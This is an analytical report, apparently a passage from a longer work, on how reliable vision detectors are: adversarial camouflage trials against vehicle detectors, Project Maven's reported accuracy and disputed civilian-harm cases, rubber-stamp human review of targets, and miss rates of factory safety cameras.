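*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO, reported a much larger effect on images of real military vehicles. The researchers used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, an SUV and a pickup truck, each driving in a circle so that the camera saw every side. The vehicles were filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away, in ordinary video by day and in infrared by day and night.

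As before, the attackers targeted YOLOv3 and had complete knowledge of it. One pattern, designed using only vehicles at 1,500 metres, reduced the detector's average precision at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. Another pattern, designed on two vehicles, had the same effect on the remaining seven.

However, this pattern was a faint overlay on the whole video frame, and nobody put it on a vehicle. It changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. An attacker would need access to the camera or its output, perhaps through a cyberattack or during maintenance. Van Lier and colleagues call their attack a worst case and consider it generally unlikely to succeed because military systems have several layers of security.

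When the attacker controlled the pixels, changes in range, viewing angle and vehicle type did little to protect the detector. The weaker effects on real cars in the outdoor trials are therefore more likely due to printing, light and loss of detail, although the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

### A whole car wrapped in a pattern

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed film, leaving parts such as the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered. They took 394 photographs of the car with and without the film, from all sides at two distances on the ground and from a roof about two storeys up. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

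Their pattern came from earlier work against YOLOv3 that used a different model of car. They tested it on six other detectors, so their trial is closer than Du and colleagues' to a real attack in which the attacker does not know which detector is in use. They also compared the real car with a computer simulation and a small physical model. The table gives the percentage of cars each detector missed without and with the pattern.

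| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8 → 59.5 | 31.6 → 19.8 | 3.9 → 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 47.3 | 4.7 → 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | not reported | not reported | 4.4 → 7.4 |
| RT-DETR | 13.1 → 63.3 | 32.8 → 62.8 | 0.0 → 2.5 |
| SSD | not reported | not reported | 14.1 → 12.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | not reported | not reported | 13.6 → 10.4 |

YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car more than four times as often as the bare one, but still found it in 83% of the photographs. Detection rates fell less for the newer YOLO versions, and two detectors missed the wrapped car less often than the bare one. The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 percentage points in simulation and by 2.5 on the real car.

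The scale model was a poor guide to the real car. YOLOv5 missed the patterned model less often than the plain one, but at full size it missed the patterned car more often. The simulation had another weakness. YOLOv5 already missed 28.8% of the bare simulated cars, and a small disturbance may be enough to hide a car that a detector can barely find.

Di and colleagues photographed the wrapped car about a week after the bare one, so the light and camera positions also differed. Such differences can affect detection more than the pattern does. Faster R-CNN missed the bare car in 13.6% of the daytime photographs, but missed the wrapped car in only 0.5% of 200 further photographs taken between late afternoon and dusk. Di and colleagues suggest that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail and leaves the car's outline, but they report no evening results for the bare car, which would be needed to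 test that explanation.

A miss rate of 17% would also offer limited protection from a camera that keeps filming. If the misses were independent, YOLOv5 would miss the car in five images in a row about once in 7,000 attempts. They would not be independent in real video, because a pattern that hides the car from one angle will probably still hide it in the next frame, so the photographs do not show how long the car could stay hidden.

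In photographs from the ground, detectors labelled the wrapped car "vase", "skateboard" and "suitcase". In 26 photographs from a drone, the labels included "snowboard", "bottle" and "cell phone". Di and colleagues conclude that the car is especially likely to be misclassified from above, where the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are out of sight. They may be right, but they give examples instead of an error rate and don't compare the wrapped car with the bare car from the same height. The detectors were trained on a general collection of everyday photographs, so they might also have failed to recognise an ordinary car from overhead.

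The pattern was designed to prevent detection, and the attacker did not choose any of these labels. The pattern disrupted the model, which then output another label from its list. Making every detector label the car a snowboard would have been harder.

### Projected patterns and repainted photographs

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs to match their surroundings. The team included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army's research laboratory. With full knowledge of a Faster R-CNN detector, they reduced its average precision from 98.3% to 18.3% on 728 aerial test images.

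Unlike the film on the Peugeot, the repainting also greatly reduced the accuracy of models that the team had not used to design it. YOLOv8's average precision on the aerial images fell from 95.4% to between 19% and 25%. The accuracy of newer, more general vision-language models in judging whether a vehicle was present fell from 96.3% to about 11%.

But Fang and colleagues could repaint all the visible parts of a vehicle to suit a single photograph, and the result didn't have to work from any other angle. Some of the effect may also be ordinary camouflage, and the model's failure is less surprising if people can't see the car in the image either. The researchers asked people which method's vehicles best matched the reference scenery, but this doesn't show whether those people would have missed the vehicles.

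The team 3D-printed model cars and small scenes, projected the patterns onto them and photographed the results with a smartphone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, which shows that the patterns can still work when projected and photographed. The experiment did not test paint or film on a full-size vehicle, or a view from the air.

### What a printer can reproduce

A projector also isn't limited to the colours a printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues measured one printer's range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours, then designed roof decals using only colours it could produce. They designed the decals with full knowledge of one detector and one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and also tested them on other models. Most of the tests used simulated aerial images.

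Limiting the attack to a smaller set of printable colours made it stronger on three of the six segmentation models that had a fixed list of labels, and weaker on two of the four detectors. Tests with 11 other decals ruled out explanations such as the number of colours or how vivid they were, and the particular hues seemed to matter.

The effects on detectors, which are more relevant to hiding a vehicle, were small. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control decal of the same size. Neither set of colours raised any detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points above the control's. They concluded that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object stuck on the roof. The same weakness makes Du and colleagues' outdoor results hard to interpret.

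Shrestha and colleagues printed the decals and photographed them, but detected no effect. The test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the rate in simulation had been 12.1%. The printed decals may therefore have worked as well as the simulated ones.

### Do the newer results answer RAND's doubts?

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argued in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that attempts to hide objects with adversarial patterns posed less risk to US military systems than academic research implied. Attackers would need detailed knowledge of the model and a practical way to deploy the pattern, and simpler methods of deception might serve them better. Hartnett and colleagues, also at RAND, tested printed patches against overhead detectors. They found the attack much harder than under the conditions of earlier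 studies, and suggested that the real threat might be lower than those studies implied.

Attackers need to know how the detector works, which is a serious obstacle, but they can sometimes overcome it. Du and colleagues point out that a target may use a published detector, which anyone can download and study. An attacker might also obtain the software and reverse-engineer it. Without that knowledge, an attacker has to hope that a pattern made for one model works on another. This worked convincingly in Fang and colleagues' edited photographs, but on the Peugeot the effect was small for most detectors and absent for two.

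Deployment looks as difficult as RAND supposed. Di and colleagues needed about a week to produce and fit the film, and had to leave the windows, wheels and lights uncovered. A military vehicle would also collect mud and dust, which could spoil a pattern that depends on exact colours. Smoke, nets and tree cover require no knowledge of the detector and can also hide a vehicle from people.

The age of the detectors is another reason for doubt. Du and colleagues' trial and the TNO study both targeted YOLOv3, and the Peugeot's film had less effect on each newer version of YOLO. One car is too little evidence to show that newer detectors are safe, especially as an attacker could design a new pattern against them. RAND's doubts remain well founded for a crew that does not know which detector is overhead. They apply less to an attacker who has a copy of the model, and hardly at all to one who can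 also alter the video feed.

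## What errors have military targeting systems made in use, and did people catch them?

The US military's first vision models made serious errors without anyone trying to fool them. In 2017 and 2018 they labelled trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus. Operators noticed these mistakes and stopped using the software. People have had more trouble catching errors when the label was plausible or even correct. Outsiders can rarely find out whether software contributed to a particular civilian death.

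### What do Maven's vision models and the Maven Smart System each do?

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The project's vision models are detectors that search drone video, and later satellite images, for objects such as people, vehicles and buildings. Engineers adapted the first ones from models that could recognise wedding cake tiers, bridal veils and grooms' suits, as the journalist Katrina Manson explains in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*. Manson covers defence technology for Bloomberg, and most of the public information about how well the models worked comes from her book *Project Maven* (2026).

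Soldiers see the results in the Maven Smart System, a digital map built by the data-analysis company Palantir that combines more than 160 intelligence feeds. Its inputs include radar and intercepted signals as well as the vision models' detections. White dots mark possible targets and show their coordinates.

The platform also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (Mosley, 2026), Manson said that Claude speeds up the steps that lead to approval of a target and helps to plan courses of action and match weapons to targets, but does not analyse the images.

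People often use the name "Maven" for both the detectors and the platform, so claims that Maven played a part in a strike are hard to interpret. Such a claim could mean that a detector found the target in a drone's video, or that the platform displayed an entry from a list that people had compiled years earlier, in which case the detector's accuracy is irrelevant.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven platform during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study, describes the exercises as a success for cooperation between soldiers and technology companies. In a test in the summer of 2020, a model scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers checked the choice and agreed, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real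 for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). In March 2026 the Pentagon made the platform a "program of record", which is meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them, though "supporting" could mean any of the functions above.

### How often were the detections right?

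Somalia was one of the first places the military tried the models, in December 2017. The models examined each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object could vanish in one frame and return in the next. If a model detected a person in 60% of frames, independently from frame to frame, the mark would appear or disappear about 12 times a second in 25-frame-per-second video.

Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that the flickering distracted the operators, who soon gave up on the software. The Maven team then sent a specialist in drone video, who persuaded them to try again. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, a model spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, *How the U.S. Military Learned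 to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong.

Later results varied with the terrain. The table adds figures from three sources: Manson's interview with The Wire China; *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of her book; and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept.

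| Place and time | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, after December 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First models, in new terrain | Accuracy below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
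| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

All of these figures come from Manson, so they do not confirm one another. She interviewed hundreds of people, but the programme's budget is secret and journalists cannot obtain its records through freedom-of-information requests. Kraus says some of her sources may have given her a curated view.

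The figures also measure different things. "More than half wrong" describes precision, while "70% success" might mean recall or something else. The last row is the most useful for judging the burden on reviewers. If 1,000 square kilometres contained 100 tanks and the models found every one, ten wrong detections per square kilometre would add 10,000 false alerts, and only about 1% of all alerts would point to real tanks.

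Much of the variation in performance comes from distribution shift, meaning that the models were used on scenes unlike their training images. The models that worked in Afghanistan had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines the background was green jungle. In Ukraine, they performed poorly on objects in snow. They also failed to distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so their output didn't show whether a strike had worked.

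The Americans responded by collecting satellite images of the Russian column outside Kyiv and having contractors retrain the models. Detection scores recovered, but only after a delay, and Manson points out that an army most needs accurate detection in the opening days of a war. Retraining a single model might also need 10,000 labelled images. The first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and so bored that some wrote obscenities on the pictures.

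The best-known later figure comes from Manson's early 2024 reporting for Bloomberg that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Such comparisons are rare. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure whether its models were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. The two percentages leave out false alerts and the models' main advantage, which is that they can search far more ground than any team of analysts.

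Accounts differ on how accurate Maven was in the desert. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that its accuracy sometimes fell below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as obstacles. According to other accounts, the models did best in the desert because so much of their training video came from there. Both could be right if the models worked well in the desert in clear weather but not after a sandstorm.

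A low success rate does more damage when the model's confidence scores don't reveal it. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental model that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images from a different sensor, taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores suggested 90%.

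The official figures Airwars quotes from later years are about speed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the intelligence agency that runs part of Maven, said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, but he did not say how many would be right.

### Target recognition aboard drones

Automatic target recognition software detects and labels possible military targets in sensor data. When it runs on a drone and jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can check the label before the drone acts on it.

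In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss a team's attempt to adapt Maven's models for this purpose. The team gathered a huge collection of images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson judges that, overall, target recognition has not been successful on these drones. *Point, click, destroy* says that Maven's models are now installed in weapons, which is compatible with her view because an installed model can still be unreliable.

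Some of the causes were organizational. Contractors delivered models late, officials fought over control, and drone makers preferred their own software. On a small boat with one camera, a splash of seawater on the lens could also make the model lose the ship it was tracking.

Manson has heard officials argue that errors matter less at sea. If the military declared an area of ocean a war zone and civilian ships left it, most of the remaining ships would be hostile, and a missile that missed would hit water. The argument has some force, because when more of the ships present are hostile, more of those a model labels hostile will be labelled correctly. But it depends on civilian ships having left and on the model recognising friendly ones, and a model that detects only that something is there cannot identify either kind.

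### A correct label at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. A man named Barakat was about 300 metres away, on his way home with two friends.

*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, draws on Manson's book to report that Maven then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat survived but lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee on the road.

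The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Whether the men were civilians therefore remains in dispute.

A test of Maven on this footage would have counted the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle and the model found it when people had not. The label could not establish who was inside or what they intended, which was what mattered for the attack. Shabibi calls it an "AI-powered attack", but in his account a person gave the order. He does not say what the commander saw on the screen, how long the commander had to decide, or what other information supported the decision.

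If Barakat is right, the people reviewing the detection failed to catch an error of status. Maven still contributed, because the vehicle might have passed unnoticed without it. Better detection can therefore lead to more wrongful attacks. Suppose that reviewers wrongly judge one civilian vehicle in 50 to be hostile. If a better detector increases the number of civilian vehicles they examine from 500 to 1,000, and their judgement stays the same, their errors rise from ten to 20. The same detection would have protected the American soldiers if the vehicle had been carrying fighters towards them.

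### Can the Somalia figures show that Maven caused harm?

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007 and keeps a minimum count of the civilians killed. Shabibi's investigation compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The table uses the figures that Bot Mutiny reproduces, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
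|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five. This may reflect a real change, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, it could easily be chance.

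Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required US forces to be nearly certain that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each change could have increased the number of strikes or the harm from each one, with or without a vision model.

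There is also reason to doubt the before-and-after comparison because, by Kraus's account, the special forces in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, so the models were not in use for part of the "after" period. Such a comparison requires knowing when the software was running and which strikes relied on it. The Pentagon seldom discloses this, and Shabibi himself considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions.

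The figures also provide weak evidence that Maven did not make strikes in Somalia much safer. Harm per strike did not fall, though looser rules could have cancelled out a real improvement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

The military itself may not always know whether AI played a part in a strike. In February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said computer vision had helped find the threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian in those strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

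When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Either nobody had kept the record needed to tell, or nobody consulted it, although advocates of AI often argue that it makes war easier to audit because the software can label and trace every piece of data.

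### The school at Minab

In February 2026, on the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in the south of the country. Mosley puts the death toll at more than 165, most of them schoolgirls. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, from about a week later, puts it at more than 170, mainly children.

A preliminary US military investigation found that the strike probably resulted from outdated intelligence. According to Mosley, the coordinates were more than a decade out of date. The preliminary finding did not attribute the strike to a vision model, but late in March the Pentagon was still investigating whether the Maven Smart System had played any part.

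Maven reportedly produced a new detection at Barisha, and people had to judge it during a raid. The likely error at Minab was already in the database when the war began. A detector could have drawn an accurate box round a building there and labelled it "building" without giving anyone a reason to stop.

Such errors predate Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA later said it had labelled the map wrongly. Manson also describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which a targeting device ran out of power. When it came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the American operators.

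Manson suggests that software might catch some of these mistakes. A program could compare the military's target list with a public map and alert a reviewer if the map shows a school where the list shows a target. That would be much simpler than recognising a tank in snow. Someone would also have to require every entry to pass the check before a strike, and allow time for a person to resolve the conflicts.

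### When operators trust a wrong label

The Patriot air-defence system made fatal errors in Iraq in 2003. It uses radar instead of cameras, and it classifies objects in the air largely by how they move. On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

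Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad and that the jet's friendly identification signal had probably failed. The crew operating the system had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

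False alarms were also likely because so many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms.

The comparison with Maven is limited because a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may die, while an analyst looking at a parked tank in a satellite image can usually wait. But the crews were the human check on the system's classification, and their training and the time pressure gave them little chance to reject it.

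### How many errors would reviewers catch?

Kraus quotes an officer who described quickly agreeing with the conclusions of the Maven software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." When Manson studied the 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, the corps's staff counted six points in the targeting process where people had traditionally been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

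The value of that final decision depends on how many wrong targets people reject. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they approve 20 wrong targets. If the picture that misled the software also misleads the reviewers, they might catch only 20% and approve 80.

| Errors caught | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share wrong |
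|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |

These numbers are invented, but in both cases the military could truthfully say that a person had approved every target. To learn which case it was in, it would have to measure the catch rate, for instance by mixing targets it knew to be wrong into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they approved. Interviewing the reviewers would be less useful, because they don't know which errors they missed.

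Processing more targets increases the number of missed errors unless accuracy or review improves. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson's work, reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people's ability to cross-check is eroding. If 10% of targets were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, they would miss 20 a day at the earlier volume and 100 at the later one. To bring that back to 20 with the same catch rate, the share of wrong targets would have to fall to 2%.

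Reviewers would probably perform worse at the higher speed. Whitworth claimed that a targeting team of 20 people, using Maven, had outperformed the 2,000 who did this work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. That may be enough to confirm a tank on open ground, but it leaves little time to find out who has been using a building.

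Airwars also quotes an Israeli intelligence source who reviewed targets proposed by a program called Lavender during the war in Gaza. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Lavender selects people by their apparent links to Hamas and is not a vision system, but his account is still relevant to Maven because it describes human review that had become a formality.

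### The case that AI could prevent errors

Lewis and Ilachinski found in their study of civilian harm that people make many targeting errors even when no software is involved. Analysts also tire and can look at only one part of the screen at a time. A detector could help most by finding people a busy analyst has missed.

Manson describes drone video in which a farmer or shepherd walked into view as US forces were about to strike. The human team took about 40 seconds to notice him. In the Texas Public Radio interview, Manson says that the AI spotted him very quickly and that the forces called off the strike in time. *Point, click, destroy* instead says that an analyst noticed him, and that the Maven team later ran the model on the same video, where it found him in less than a second. If the second version is correct, the model did not save him, though it might have saved someone in a faster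 strike. Manson also reports that models sometimes located US Marines during a battle quickly enough for commanders to account for them before calling in a missile.

A detector used this way can be much less accurate than one that proposes targets, because a false alarm leads to a pause instead of an attack. Suppose civilians enter the area before 100 strikes and analysts notice them in time in 80 cases. A detector that found them in half of the remaining 20 would give forces a chance to stop ten more strikes. False alarms would cause some needless delays, during which a few real targets might escape.

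Two other claims by members of the Maven team go further than the evidence. One member wrote that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Maven was not involved in that strike. A detector might have drawn attention to the children near the car, but the forces had also mistaken an aid worker for a militant, and a correct label of "car" or "person" would not have corrected that mistake. The machine did worse than humans in the tests that produced the 60% figure, although another member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

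A person and a model together could still do better than either one alone. If analysts miss 16% of objects and Maven misses 40%, together they would miss only 6.4% if their errors were independent, and somewhat more if snow or tree cover hampered both. The pair could never miss more than the analysts do alone, as long as the analysts keep searching for themselves, but this benefit is lost if they look only where the software has drawn a box.

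Fewer errors per strike also may not reduce total harm, because Maven is partly meant to find more targets and attack them sooner. If strikes increased as much as they did in Somalia, from 64 to 153, total civilian deaths would rise by about 20% even if the system halved the deaths per strike.

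## What happens when a factory camera misses a person or a fault?

A factory camera's misses are harder to notice than its false alarms because the machines keep running. The harm from either error depends partly on whether the machine or process has a safe state, a condition it can stay in without hurting anyone while people deal with the fault. The table compares three uses of factory cameras. A camera that measures the liquid in a tank gives a number instead of a label, but it can make similar errors by reporting more liquid than the tank holds, or less.

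| Use | False positive | False negative | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting products | Plant scraps a good part | Customer gets a faulty part | Hold the part for a person to check |
| Stopping a machine near people | Needless stop | Machine moves towards a person | Usually standing still |
| Measuring the level in a tank | Reading too high, tank runs low | Reading too low, tank overflows | Depends on the process |

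Holding a doubtful part costs little, but a factory can do it only until the part ships. A robot arm can usually stop safely, unless it has pinned someone. Some processes have no simple safe state. Closing the inlet keeps a water tank from overflowing, but if the tank cools a reactor, the reactor may overheat.

### How far does a person walk while the camera misses them?

A protective stop is a safety function that halts a machine before a person can reach its moving parts. The sensor has to detect the person far enough away to leave time for the machine to stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard on the subject, calls this gap the separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

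S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z.

K is the person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D_DS is how far a body part can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds. Z allows for things such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

Suppose a robot and its camera need 0.4 seconds to respond and stop, D_DS is 200 mm and Z is 100 mm. The separation distance is 1,600 × 0.4 + 200 + 100 = 940 mm. If the camera takes 10 frames a second and the detector misses the person in the first five, detection comes 0.5 seconds late, and the person has walked another 800 mm. They are now 140 mm from the danger zone and will reach it in about 0.09 seconds, but the robot still needs 0.4 seconds to stop. To allow for the delay, the engineer would have to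 increase the separation distance to 1,740 mm.

That solution requires a known limit on how many frames in a row the detector can miss. No distance is long enough if the detector never recognises the person. Ordinary testing may not reveal this problem. Pilz explains that engineers who measure T use the highest of 10 measurements, which is reasonable for a brake whose stopping time varies little. But if a detector completely misses one person in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten tests with different people will find nothing wrong. If the same engineer in the same overalls makes all ten approaches, the results are weak evidence that the detector will recognise anyone else.

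The standard includes cameras that detect changes to a reference pattern and cameras that use stereo vision to measure depth. Both methods can detect an object without recognising it as a person.

### Why more frames may not help

If a detector checks ten frames a second and misses a person in 5% of them, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses five particular frames in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. At 36,000 frames an hour, a run of at least five misses would still occur about once in every 94 hours that someone spent in view.

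If crouching or dark clothing causes every miss, and the one person in 20 it affects is missed in every frame, the detector still misses 5% of frames. But it misses a person in all five frames 160,000 times as often as it would if the misses were independent. A test that counted only frames would give both detectors the same 95% recall.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but those caused by a car's reflective surface as likely to persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that tracking software usually treats detections as independent, even though those close together in time are highly correlated.

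The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall miss rate. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead prevented more collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The duration of the gaps had a much greater effect. For a robot cell, the most useful test result would therefore be the longest run of missed frames for each person, posture and type of clothing.

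### How well do cameras find people near robots?

Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, tested a stop rule that relied on a single camera. They added simulated robots, spaced a metre apart, to street video from two fixed, elevated cameras. Each robot was supposed to stop when a pedestrian came within 0.5 metres, but it kept moving if the detector missed the pedestrian.

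The detector found only 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other. As a result, the rule failed to call for a stop in 56.7% and 77.5%, respectively, of the cases where a person was too close. Missed people caused more of these failures than errors in estimating distance did.

In the first scene, a safety margin on the estimated distance cut the share of dangers that the robots missed from 40.6% to 15.1%, but raised the share of time they spent stopped for no reason from 1.1% to 11.7%. The miss rates count a danger as caught if any pedestrian triggered the stop.

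These miss rates are probably much worse than those of a well-designed robot cell, because the people were small in the image and the detector had no extra training for the scenes. The camera angle is a more general concern, because a camera mounted above a robot cell can also look almost straight down. In six frames from a third camera with that kind of view, the detector found 9% of the people.

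Machinery can also hide part of a worker. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested a model that follows a worker's movements so that a robot can start its part of the job at the right moment. The model's accuracy was 77.14% when the worker's face was covered, 43.17% when the upper body was covered and 30.00% when the whole body was covered. Low light reduced accuracy by only 4%. The model had not been trained on covered bodies. Its errors would make the robot help at the wrong time, which is different from failing to detect the worker at all.

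Some designs do not need to recognise a person. In a factory trial, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) used a neural network to estimate how much of the space around a robot was occupied. The robot stopped if the network estimated that more than 0.1% of its workspace was occupied. If the network found something only in a surrounding strip, 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide, the robot slowed to 70% of normal speed. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cross that strip in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, so the system had little time to react. The developers call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

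Another option is to keep the model out of the stopping decision, so that a missed person cannot directly prevent a stop. The camera in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) records where people walk and proposes new protective zone boundaries for a safety engineer to review. If the camera repeatedly misses people in the same place, it could still propose a zone that is too small, so the engineer needs another way to check where people walk.

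### What would accident reports miss?

A good accident record is weak evidence that a camera reliably detects people. Suppose a camera misses one approach in 20, but the robot's arm is in the person's path in only one of every 1,000 missed approaches. An injury would occur about once in 20,000 approaches. With 50 approaches a day, the plant would average 400 days between injuries, even though the camera missed two or three approaches a day.

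An injury report may record only that a robot struck a worker. To find out whether the detector was at fault, investigators would need the stored video, the detector's output for each frame and the software version. A missed product defect is even harder to trace, because the part may break months later in another company's machine. To find such errors before anyone gets hurt, a plant could save video of near misses and regularly send parts with known defects down the production line.

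### Defect inspection when the light changes

Many inspection models learn only from images of good parts. They give each new image an anomaly score, which measures how much it differs from the training images, and reject the part if the score is above a threshold. A new lamp or a moved camera can therefore make a good part look faulty, as *NFAD* (2026) explains.

Glare interfered with the system that inspected hoods on an assembly line in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026). The engineers added lamps, fitted a polarising lens and retrained the model on images taken in the new light. The defect detector then agreed with the reference inspections about 85% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were false positives on white hoods, where the lit icons on the control panel looked like surface defects. If the same error rate held in production and only 2% of hoods were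 faulty, the system would reject several good hoods for every bad one.

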